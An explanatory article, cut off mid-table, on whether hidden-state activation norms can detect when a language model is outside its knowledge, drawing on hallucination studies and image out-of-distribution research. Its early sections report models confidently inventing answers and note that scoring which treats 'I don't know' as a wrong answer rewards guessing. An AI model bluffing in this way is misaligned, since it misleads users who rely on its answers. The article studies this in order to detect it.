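# Can activation norms tell when a language model is outside its knowledge?

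## What is an activation norm, and what does it mean to be outside a model's knowledge?

An activation norm is a number that measures the size of a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes while processing an input. Image-recognition researchers use it to detect images unlike those a network was trained on, because the norm tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images. Anyone who runs a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can take the same measurement with little extra computation. It might therefore help with an old problem, which is that these models give fluent answers whether or not their training supplied the facts.

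In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations, and the paper traces them to two causes. First, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a date that appeared once or never in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong right after training on it. Second, most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can score higher by guessing.

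Newer models know more, but their knowledge still has gaps. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall across professional subjects, the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly. On the rest, it matters whether the model declines to answer or makes something up.

If someone had read one number from inside DeepSeek-V3 while it processed Kalai's name, could they have used a low value to flag the answer before anyone relied on it?

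### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the computation into three phases. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers revises those vectors, and an unembedding step turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

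Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "Kalai" can reflect the "Adam" before it. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The residual stream passes from layer to layer, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. For each token, it holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

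After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, a step called the final normalisation. It then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. A decoding rule picks one token, for instance the most probable. The program appends that token to the text and runs the computation again to produce the next token. Even a short date takes several passes, and each pass creates new hidden states.

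"The norm of a question" is ambiguous without a specific layer and token. A twelve-token question in a model with 32 layers produces 33 vectors per token, counting the embedding, or 396 in total. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, read the hidden state at the last token of a name, because the early layers gather the whole name there. Other options are the last token of the question, where the answer begins, and the tokens of the answer itself. A result at one of these positions may not hold at another.

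### The L1 and L2 norms

Two ways of measuring size recur in this literature. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The L2 norm is the vector's ordinary straight-line length: square the entries, add them and take the square root. For the vector (3, 4):

L1 = |3| + |4| = 7

L2 = √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5

The vector (−3, 4) gives the same two results, since neither norm depends on sign. The vector (5, 0) also has an L2 norm of 5, but its L1 norm is 5 rather than 7. Among vectors with the same L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when the activity is spread across more entries, so the choice of norm matters. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues) uses the L1 norm for image classifiers, where researchers usually say "feature norm". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the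 L2 norm for names in language models.

A norm reduces the hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers, to a single number and discards the vector's direction. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which directions matter. A probe can use far more of the hidden state, but someone has to collect the labels and train it, while a norm needs only a cut-off.

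### Three things a detector might look for

Image researchers call an input in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For a network trained on ten kinds of everyday object, a photograph of a house number is OOD. This distinction is harder to make for a language model, because its training text covers an enormous range of subjects. A question about an obscure person is ordinary English in which only the name is new. "Outside the model's knowledge" could therefore mean at least three things, and in practice they don't always occur together.

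Being outside a model's knowledge could mean that the input is unfamiliar. Cheang and colleagues use the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model may complete with "Portland" although it has learned nothing about any such person. The clearest case is an input about something invented. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that do not exist. Models made up a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked for one, but answered incorrectly only 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether the thing existed. The input was equally unfamiliar in both cases, so what a model does with an unfamiliar input also depends on the question.

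Being outside a model's knowledge could instead mean lacking a fact about something familiar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes it decline to answer by default, and a competing mechanism that overrides this default when the model recognises a name. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the second mechanism can still suppress the refusal, and the model then invents an answer. A detector of unfamiliar names would not flag such a question, because the name is familiar.

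Being outside a model's knowledge could also mean giving a wrong answer, whatever the cause. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Obama's name is very common in training text, and it appears beside "Chicago" so often that the association produces the error. A model can also guess correctly about someone who never appeared in its training text.

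The labels used in experiments tend to blur these distinctions. Ferrando and colleagues call an entity known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the rest. They acknowledge that a model may guess some attributes, or know an entity but fail on the attributes they test. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an exact-match check can also mark a valid answer wrong because the reference list leaves it out. A signal may do well against one set of labels and badly against another, so it matters which set a paper used.

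### Why not just use the model's own probabilities?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a low probability for the token it produces is an obvious warning sign. Scores built from these probabilities measure output confidence. The simplest is the probability of the answer's first token. Others use the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, or the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same answer, and measures the spread over the groups.

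A confidence-free signal comes from a model's hidden states rather than its output probabilities. Activation norms and probes are both examples. Such a signal may still rise and fall with output confidence, but if the two always moved together, there would be little reason to compute both.

Another measure would be useful because models can be confidently wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens even when the model is able to answer correctly. They collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, put them inside a longer prompt, such as a chatty request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. For each certainty score, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. Models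 with extra training to follow instructions did worse. In one such version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. The follow-up, *HACK* (2025), reports a range of 9% to 43% across models, prompts and certainty measures.

These percentages are shares of a selected group of errors, from prompts that the researchers chose because they provoke mistakes, so they don't estimate how often a chatbot is confidently wrong in ordinary use. Right answers were also more certain than wrong ones overall, so output confidence is informative. But Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out another source of confident error, where a model has learned a falsehood, such as a common human misconception, as its answer.

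A model's hidden state may contain signs of uncertainty that its output does not show. Liang and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a mathematics question put to a very small model. The sampled answers agreed on the same wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one question, and it does not show whether the vector's length, as well as its direction, would have indicated uncertainty.

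### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

To turn a norm into a decision, one picks a threshold, accepts inputs at or above it and rejects those below. Here are six invented questions, each about a different person, with the norm at the person's name:

| Norm | Is the name familiar? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | yes | right |
| 10 | yes | wrong |
| 9 | no | right, by luck |
| 7 | yes | right |
| 6 | no | wrong |
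| 5 | no | wrong |

No threshold perfectly separates the familiar names from the unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 10 excludes every unfamiliar name but also the familiar one at 7. Lowering it to 7 includes every familiar name but also the unfamiliar one at 9.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Here the familiar names are the positive cases. Three familiar and three unfamiliar names make nine pairs, and the familiar name has the larger norm in all but one, where its norm is 7 and the unfamiliar name's is 9. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, as it would be if unfamiliar names had the larger norms.

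Suppose the norms stay the same but right answers are now the positive cases. The right answers have norms of 12, 9 and 7, and the wrong ones 10, 6 and 5. The right answer has the larger norm in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC falls to 0.78. With real data, changing which cases are compared can lower the score much more. In Cheang and colleagues' tests on a Llama model, the probability of the answer scored 0.86 at telling correct answers from errors that had no strong learned link to the subject. It scored 0.49, no better than chance, when the errors rested on such a link, as "Chicago" does for Obama.

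FPR95 is a stricter measure. It is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only three familiar names, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold can be no higher than 7. One of the three unfamiliar names, the one at 9, is then accepted too, and the FPR95 is 33%. If the familiar name at 7 had scored 4 instead, the threshold would have to drop to 4, every unfamiliar name would be accepted, and the FPR95 would rise to 100%. A few familiar inputs with small norms can therefore make the FPR95 very poor while the AUROC remains tolerable.

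Neither measure accounts for how common unfamiliar questions are. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions about familiar people and 60 about unfamiliar ones, and its detector has an FPR95 of 33%. At the FPR95 threshold, it flags 40 of the questions about unfamiliar people and 50 of those about familiar people, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

### Abstention, coverage and risk

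A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the question to another source, such as a search engine or a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the toy set, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 50% risk. If the system abstains whenever the norm is below 7, it answers four questions and gets one wrong, so coverage falls to 67% and risk to 25%. Raising the threshold to 10 removes two correct answers and leaves one correct answer and one error about a familiar person, so coverage falls to 33% and risk rises back to 50%.

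Real models differ widely in how readily they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about a broad range of entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that matched the entity on 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. These figures imply a coverage of about 69% and a risk of 44% for Llama, against 97% and 60% for Gemma. Abstaining more also means answering fewer questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half of them.

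Some published "hallucination rates" use a different denominator from risk in this sense. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals has a risk of 25% but a hallucination rate of 50%. The lowest rate on its test is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so at least one current model nearly always avoids a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

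A model can also make few errors because it often declines to answer, whatever the question. In *PhantomBench*, the models that abstained most on nonexistent things also tended to abstain more on real ones. Declining questions at random lowers coverage but, on average, doesn't change risk. A norm is useful as a trigger for abstaining only if the questions it removes are disproportionately ones the model would have got wrong.

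## Why would an unfamiliar input produce a smaller norm?

Most of the evidence that unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms comes from image classifiers, where the effect is also easier to explain. An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers and ends with one hidden state, a vector that represents the whole picture. For each class it was trained on, such as "dog" or "truck", it multiplies each entry of that vector by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, or logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. An ordinary classifier has no class for "something else", so even a picture of something entirely new gets a set of probabilities over the existing classes.

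According to Park and colleagues, *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) was the first paper to use the norm for this problem. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it other images, such as characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The hidden state that feeds the logits had an average norm of 94.90 for digits and 32.27 for unknown images, although the network had trained only on digits. Its probabilities were much less helpful, because it gave most of the Devanagari characters a high probability of being some digit. When the probability threshold was set to let through only 1 in 100 of these characters, the network accepted and correctly classified just 7.8% of the digits.

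Dhamija and colleagues then widened the gap on purpose. They added handwritten letters to the training data as examples of unknown things, and they trained the network with a new loss, a formula for the error that training reduces. One part of it pushes the network to give a letter the same probability for all ten digits. The other part acts on the norm directly:

for a digit: penalty = (minimum norm − norm)², if the norm is below the minimum, and otherwise 0

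for a letter: penalty = norm²

The ideal hidden state for a letter is therefore the zero vector. If the network adds no constants to the logits, a zero vector makes every logit zero whatever the weights are, so each digit gets a probability of 10%. With this loss, the average norm was 76.80 for digits and 2.19 for unknown images, and the share of digits correctly classified at the 1-in-100 threshold rose to 96.6%.

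Using only the first part of the loss, which doesn't include the norm, had almost the same effect, with average norms of 50.14 and 1.50. Training the network to have low confidence on letters was enough to shrink their hidden states, which suggests that the norm and the classifier's confidence are closely linked. The choice of letters mattered, because training with letters as the unknown examples made a network robust to photographs, but training with photographs did not make one robust to letters.

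### Missing features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for why the gap appears even in a network that has never trained on an unknown example. During training, each unit (an individual entry of the hidden state) comes to detect some pattern that helps to tell the known classes apart. A picture of a known object activates many of these detectors. A picture of a new kind of object activates fewer, because detectors for that object's own patterns weren't needed to tell the known classes apart. On this view, a method for detecting unfamiliar images works by registering the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

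One experiment to find the source of the smaller norms used a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Pictures from the six known classes produced an average of about 10 strongly active units (those with an activation above 1), and pictures from the other four produced about 6.

The units that stay inactive on an unfamiliar input should be ones that respond to the object and not to its background. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on photographs in which the objects were already outlined. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven others as novel. They blurred each object of a known kind, left the background sharp, and recorded which units changed. A unit that became less active was detecting something about the object. Some units became more active, which means they respond when something about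 the object is absent.

For the novel picture whose highest logit was lowest, units that detect the presence of an object, and normally raise the logit, contributed 6.23 less than they do for a typical picture of that class. Units that signal an absence and lower the logit accounted for another 1.11 of the shortfall, and all remaining units for 0.18. Across the 857 novel pictures, the presence units accounted for virtually all of the variation in the score. However, the absence units become more active when the familiar object is missing, which increases the norm of the hidden state. The norm can therefore be smaller for novel pictures only if the loss of activity in the presence units outweighs this increase.

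The hypothesis also led to three testable predictions. First, the highest logit should detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state lies from the nearest class average without singling out the units relevant to that class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.88 for the logit and 0.60 for the distance. On the harder of two tests with ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.52. Second, hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from novel ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Third, training on more classes should improve detection, because the network learns more features that a novel object can lack. Adding 80 classes to a 10-class problem raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, and novel pictures still activated fewer units than known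 ones.

A detector that looks for missing features can overlook a novel object in a picture that also contains a familiar one, because the familiar object activates its usual features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. Similarly, a question to a language model about an unknown person contains one unfamiliar name among ordinary words, and measuring the hidden state at the name corresponds to scoring one object. Novel things that resemble known ones are also hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of classifiers to confidently mistake such things for familiar ones.

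### The classifier hidden in a layer

The familiarity hypothesis is mainly about logits, but Park and colleagues address the norm itself. They trained a network with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and found that its norms still separated familiar from unfamiliar images even though they went down during training. An older argument, that ordinary training lengthens the hidden states of familiar images because longer vectors give larger logits and a smaller loss, therefore can't fully explain the separation.

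Their own explanation starts with the hidden state *a* at some layer of a simple classifier. The classifier uses ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For any one picture, each unit in the later layers is either on or off. Given that pattern, all the remaining layers together amount to a single multiplication:

logits = C × a

C is a table of coefficients with one row per class and one column per unit. It differs from picture to picture because different pictures turn on different units. A positive coefficient in the "dog" row means that activity in the corresponding unit raises the dog logit.

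Replacing every positive coefficient with +1 and every other coefficient with −1 gives a cruder classifier, which Park and colleagues call the hidden classifier. Its score for a class is the total activity of the units marked +1 minus that of the units marked −1.

Suppose a layer has four units and the pattern for "dog" is (+, −, +, −). A picture with the hidden state (2, 0, 1, 0) gets a score of

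2 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 3

and its L1 norm is also 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3. The two numbers agree because the active units are exactly the ones marked +. A picture with the hidden state (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gets a score of

0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

while its L1 norm is 2. Half of its activity is in units that count against the class.

Park and colleagues' theorem generalises the first case. If training aligns the on/off pattern of a familiar picture with the +/− pattern of its class, the L1 norm converges to the highest score of the hidden classifier. When the alignment is imperfect, the error has a limit:

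0 ≤ L1 norm − score for a class ≤ (largest entry of a) × (sign mismatch)

A unit adds 2 to the sign mismatch if it is on where the pattern has − or off where the pattern has +. The second picture has two such units, so its mismatch is 4. Its largest entry is 0.5, so the gap can be at most 0.5 × 4 = 2, and it is exactly 2.

The left-hand side of this inequality means that an input's norm is never smaller than any of its class scores. A small norm therefore rules out high class scores, but the scores can also be low when the norm is large. We can conclude that an unfamiliar picture has a smaller norm than a familiar one only if the unfamiliar picture also gets low scores from the hidden classifier and its sign mismatch isn't large enough to make up the difference. Park and colleagues rely on earlier theory about classifiers for the first condition, and that theory has conditions of its own.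 The theorem thus explains what the norm measures in a well-trained classifier, but not why unfamiliar inputs would score low.

In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, and the gap between the norm and the classifiers' highest score shrank as the signs aligned.

The theorem doesn't depend on what the classes mean, so the norm should work even if the labels are nonsense. Park and colleagues tested this by training the same type of network on the CIFAR-10 pictures under five labelling schemes. They then used the norm to separate unfamiliar images, such as house numbers and textures, first from the training pictures and then from new pictures of the kinds used in training.

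| Labels used in training | Separation from training pictures | Separation from new familiar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Real categories | yes | yes |
| A separate class for each picture, with altered copies of it | yes | yes |
| A separate class for each picture, without copies | yes | no |
| One of two labels at random | yes | no |
| The same label for every picture | no | no |

The bottom row shows that the effect depends on learning to tell pictures apart. There, where the network gives every picture the same label, the norm doesn't become a detector. The two rows above it show that this isn't enough. With random labels, a network can do well only by memorising individual pictures, and its norm is then large for those pictures but not for others like them. The large norm carries over to new pictures only if the members of each class have something in common.

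It isn't obvious which of these cases applies to a language model. A norm that was large only for memorised items would be a poor detector of unfamiliar kinds of picture, but it might be a good way to tell whether a model knows a fact such as a birthday, which it can know only by memorising it.

Park and colleagues also found that detection improved when the on/off patterns were more diverse, as long as the network had more than one label to learn. Patterns are diverse when each unit is on for some pictures and off for others.

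### Dividing by the number of active units

The second picture in the example shows a flaw in the plain norm. An inactive unit adds zero to the L1 norm whether or not the class pattern requires it to be off, so a familiar picture's norm is no larger when the correct units are off. If the unfamiliar picture's hidden state were (1, 1, 1, 1), its norm would be 4, more than the familiar picture's 3, and the detector would wrongly rank the unfamiliar picture as more familiar.

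To correct this, Park and colleagues propose the negative-aware norm:

negative-aware norm = L1 norm ÷ number of active units

For ReLU units, the measure is the average activation of the active units. The familiar picture, (2, 0, 1, 0), has two active units and scores 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The unfamiliar one, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has four and scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Even (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a larger total than the familiar picture, scores only 4 ÷ 4 = 1.

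Dietterich and Guyer found more active units in familiar pictures, while Park and colleagues found fewer, because they defined "active" differently. Dietterich and Guyer's result held for all but the smallest activations, whereas Park and colleagues count every unit above zero. Both results are consistent with familiar inputs activating a few units strongly and unfamiliar inputs activating many units weakly. If so, how activity is distributed over the units carries information that is missing from the total.

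The effect of the correction depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the plain L1 norm from 0.924 to 0.949 and lowered the FPR95 from 43% to 30%. The difference was far larger with ImageNet as the familiar data. Park and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common image network, and four sets of unfamiliar images: plants, two collections of scenes, and textures. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 as percentages.

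| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | AUROC on textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L1 norm | 57.99 | 95.22 | 59.21 |
| Negative-aware norm | 92.32 | 31.59 | 88.09 |
| Highest probability | 86.88 | 50.06 | 84.90 |
| Highest logit | 90.05 | 42.25 | 88.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.20 | 46.34 | 95.52 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 90.27 | 44.38 | 94.24 |
| SSD, a distance to clusters of training images | 90.95 | 42.92 | 96.96 |

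An FPR95 of 95.22% is about what guessing would give, so the plain norm was close to useless here. The result is specific to the layer as well as the dataset. Park and colleagues measured the norm inside this ResNet-50's projection head, a small extra network on top of the main layers. In a ResNet-50 without a projection head, they measured it at the last main layer, where the plain norm's AUROC was 87.09, slightly better than the negative-aware norm's 86.33. Whether the correction is worth making can therefore differ between two versions of the same architecture.

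The negative-aware norm has the best average in the table, but the distance scores clearly beat it on textures. At the FPR95 threshold, SSD wrongly accepted 12% of the texture images, against 43% for the negative-aware norm. Park and colleagues attribute this to the norm being a classifier's confidence, since classifiers can be overconfident about images far from their training data. These results also qualify Dietterich and Guyer's first prediction. The highest logit easily beat the Mahalanobis distance when the novel classes came from the same collection as the known ones, but here the two have almost the same average, and the distance is well ahead on textures.

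Dividing the SSD distance by the negative-aware norm gave an average AUROC of 93.42, higher than either score alone. The norm is also practical because it needs no labels, stored training images or tuning. When Park and colleagues used a network trained without category labels, the negative-aware norm averaged 87.61, against 84.07 for the distance to the nearest training images and 77.16 for SSD.

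### The norm as a form of confidence

Park and colleagues' result means that, in a classifier, the norm is a confidence score, though of a classifier inside the network. The norm may therefore not supply information independent of the model's confidence.

At the last layer, the norm is also tied more directly to the model's confidence. If a hidden state's direction is fixed, the logits are proportional to its length. Suppose a picture has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, so the softmax gives the first class a probability of 67%. If the hidden state keeps its direction but shrinks to half its length, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 51%, though the ranking of the classes doesn't change. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the length of the logit vector lies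 between two multiples of the hidden state's norm, and that the weights determine those multiples.

Some researchers treat the link between norm and confidence as a nuisance. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes a method that estimates how typical a hidden state is of the training data. Dividing each hidden state by its norm first, to separate the image's content from the classifier's confidence, strongly improved detection of images very unlike the training data.

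The norm and the output probabilities are still not interchangeable. A hidden state with a large norm may point midway between two classes, giving logits of, say, 10, 10 and 0, and then the highest probability is only about 50%. A hidden state can also be long in a direction that has no effect on any logit, a possibility that Dhamija and colleagues raise in discussing their loss. So even in a classifier, the norm may contain information that output confidence doesn't. But the norm is "confidence-free" only in that it is computed without the output probabilities, and a classifier that is overconfident about an input will often have a large norm for it too. In a language model, the final normalisation changes the relationship between norm and confidence.

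### How the signal fades from layer to layer

Park and colleagues left open why unfamiliar inputs get low scores. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) proposes a mechanism, which Kang, Setlur and colleagues arrived at while studying what a network predicts when its input is nothing like its training data.

They argue that predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend to move towards a constant. This constant is often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, for example 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts a number and its uncertainty, it is the average of the training values with a wide margin of error.

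Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three kinds of loss. Most of the data were images, but one dataset was Amazon reviews, which they gave to DistilBERT, a small text transformer. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate small model to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the best constant. In the networks that predict their own uncertainty, the uncertainty output grew as the inputs became less familiar, so the outputs were not all simply shrinking towards zero.

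At each layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases, which are the same for every input. After training, the weights respond strongly to a limited number of directions, and the hidden states of familiar inputs lie mostly along them. The hidden states of unfamiliar inputs align less well with these directions, so the multiplication produces a smaller vector. This shrinkage builds up over the layers, until the biases largely determine the output.

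In an invented example, a layer's weights pass on only the first of two entries. A familiar input, (5, 0), and an unfamiliar one, (3, 4), both arrive with a length of 5. The familiar input keeps that length, while the unfamiliar one leaves with a length of 3. If the next two layers each pass on 60% of the unfamiliar input's remaining length, it falls to 1.8 and then to about 1.1. A bias of 1 is small compared with the familiar input's length of 5 but nearly as large as the unfamiliar input's final length.

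In this example, the two inputs have the same norm when they reach the first layer and differ only in direction. The smaller norm appears afterwards because of the poor alignment. If real networks behave this way, a detector that measures the hidden state's direction could find the difference earlier than one that measures its norm.

Kang and colleagues measured each step in networks they had trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, using increasingly rotated digits and increasingly noisy pictures. In the later layers, as the rotation or noise increased, the hidden state after multiplication by the weights shrank, and a smaller share of the hidden state lay along the weights' main directions. To isolate the effect of the biases, they computed the network's output with the hidden state near the end set to zero, and it closely matched the best constant prediction. They found the same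 trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

They also proved a version of the argument for a simplified case. The network has ReLU units and no biases, and it distinguishes two classes. Training proceeds in infinitely small steps and fits every training example. The network is also deeper and wider than a smaller one that could already fit the data with weights of limited size. Under these assumptions, each layer's weights come close to responding to a single direction. If the hidden states of unfamiliar inputs have little component along that direction at even one layer, the final output must be small on average. For familiar inputs, the average norm of the hidden states stays above a minimum at every layer.

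The theorem applies to inputs that miss the favoured direction, but it doesn't establish that unfamiliar inputs will miss it. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they will, because training never adjusts the network to such inputs, and they support this with their measurements. The bound on the output is also loose. It includes a term that arises because the weights are only approximately one-directional. In the theorem as stated, this term doesn't vanish however many layers the network has, although a tighter version in the proof does.

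Kang and colleagues also show that in a two-class network whose only bias is at the output, the value of that bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If those labels occur in about the same proportions as in the whole training set, the bias approximates the best constant prediction. Real networks have biases in many layers and usually more than two classes, so the result doesn't cover them, and the evidence for them comes from measurements.

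Transformers rescale their hidden states repeatedly, but this doesn't necessarily prevent gradual shrinking. Kang and colleagues found similar trends when they trained versions of their digit and CIFAR-10 networks with layer normalisation, the rescaling that many transformers use. This is possible because they measured the hidden state after its multiplication by the weights. Normalisation can give two vectors the same length before the multiplication, but the one that aligns poorly with the weights will still come out shorter. These were small image networks, though, and none had the residual stream of a language model.

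### Abstention as the default output

If unfamiliar inputs push a network towards a constant output, one could try to make that output a safe one. Kang and colleagues tested this idea with image classifiers that could abstain. A correct answer earned a reward of +1, a wrong answer −4, and abstaining 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80%.

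They trained one network to predict the reward of each option, including abstention, and then chose the option with the highest predicted reward. On CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, picking the same class every time is right in 10% of cases, so the average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so the best constant prediction for abstention is 0, compared with −3.5 for each class. A network that falls back on these predictions will abstain because 0 is the highest of these values. For comparison, a standard classifier learned to predict the correct class. Abstaining is never the correct class, so the classifier's constant prediction gives abstention no weight.

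On all four datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, although nobody had trained it on unfamiliar images or set a threshold. The standard classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network outperformed the classifier by more as the images became less familiar. It came fairly close to a third system, which had an unfair advantage because Kang and colleagues had adjusted its confidence using the unfamiliar test images. They were not trying to find the best method of abstaining, and they expect existing methods to do better.

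The experiment shows that what a network does when it lacks information depends on what it was rewarded for on average. For a language model that has only learned to predict text, the constant prediction is instead how often each token occurs in its training text, so falling back on it would produce common words rather than a refusal. Kang and colleagues' argument is about the output that remains when the input has little influence, not the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues discuss in their argument about test scoring.

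### Inputs that make the norm grow

Kang and colleagues also report cases where the pattern reversed. In one case, they altered images of digits with a standard adversarial attack, which changes the pixels slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error. The altered images were less like the training data than the originals, but their hidden states were larger throughout the network, and the predictions moved further from the best constant. A likely reason is that the attack aligns hidden states more closely with the weights. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that such attacks would easily hide a novel object, because they only need to raise the logit of one known class.

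The other exception, which didn't involve an attack, was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, the norms became smaller, as expected. But when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered individual pixels, the norms became larger and the network predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the norms grew because the noise added a feature the network had learned to detect, even though the picture as a whole was unfamiliar.

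Both exceptions are consistent with the proposed mechanism, but they limit what a norm can detect. A large norm indicates that the input activates features the network has learned, and an input can do that without otherwise resembling the training data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict which unfamiliar inputs will produce smaller norms. The problem also extends beyond a few odd inputs. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that some image models violate the basic assumption behind the negative-aware norm, and suggests that methods of this kind may need special training.

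## When do norms mislead in image models?

Adversarial changes and impulse noise raised the norm in Kang and colleagues' tests. Norms can also mislead on ordinary photographs if they are measured at the wrong layer, a few units respond far too strongly, or the input is unusually large. Training can also leave a model with norms that have little to do with familiarity.

### The choice of layer

A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, processes a picture in a series of blocks, each a small group of layers. Each block outputs a stack of grids called channels, and the entries in a channel measure how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured the norm after every block of a ResNet18 they had trained on CIFAR-10. After the last block, unfamiliar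 pictures had large norms that were hard to distinguish from those of familiar pictures. One block earlier, the unfamiliar pictures had clearly smaller norms than the familiar ones.

FeatureNorm sets the negative entries of each channel to zero, takes the channel's L2 norm, and averages the norms over all channels. If one channel contains 3, 4, −2 and 0 and the other contains 0, 0, 1 and 0, the −2 becomes 0, the norms are 5 and 1, and the FeatureNorm is 3.

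To choose a block without having any unfamiliar pictures, Yu and colleagues made substitutes. They cut each training picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the object but keeps most of its edges and textures. For each block they then computed

NormRatio = FeatureNorm of the original picture ÷ FeatureNorm of the shuffled picture

and averaged it over the training set. A high ratio means that the block responds to whole objects, and they used the block with the highest one. The table compares the resulting detector with the best of the other methods they tested, all of which used the network's output.

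| Network | Familiar data | Chosen block | FPR95, FeatureNorm | FPR95, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | second to last | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| WRN28 | CIFAR-10 | second to last | 13.5% | 28.7% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | third to last | 39.3% | 46.5% |
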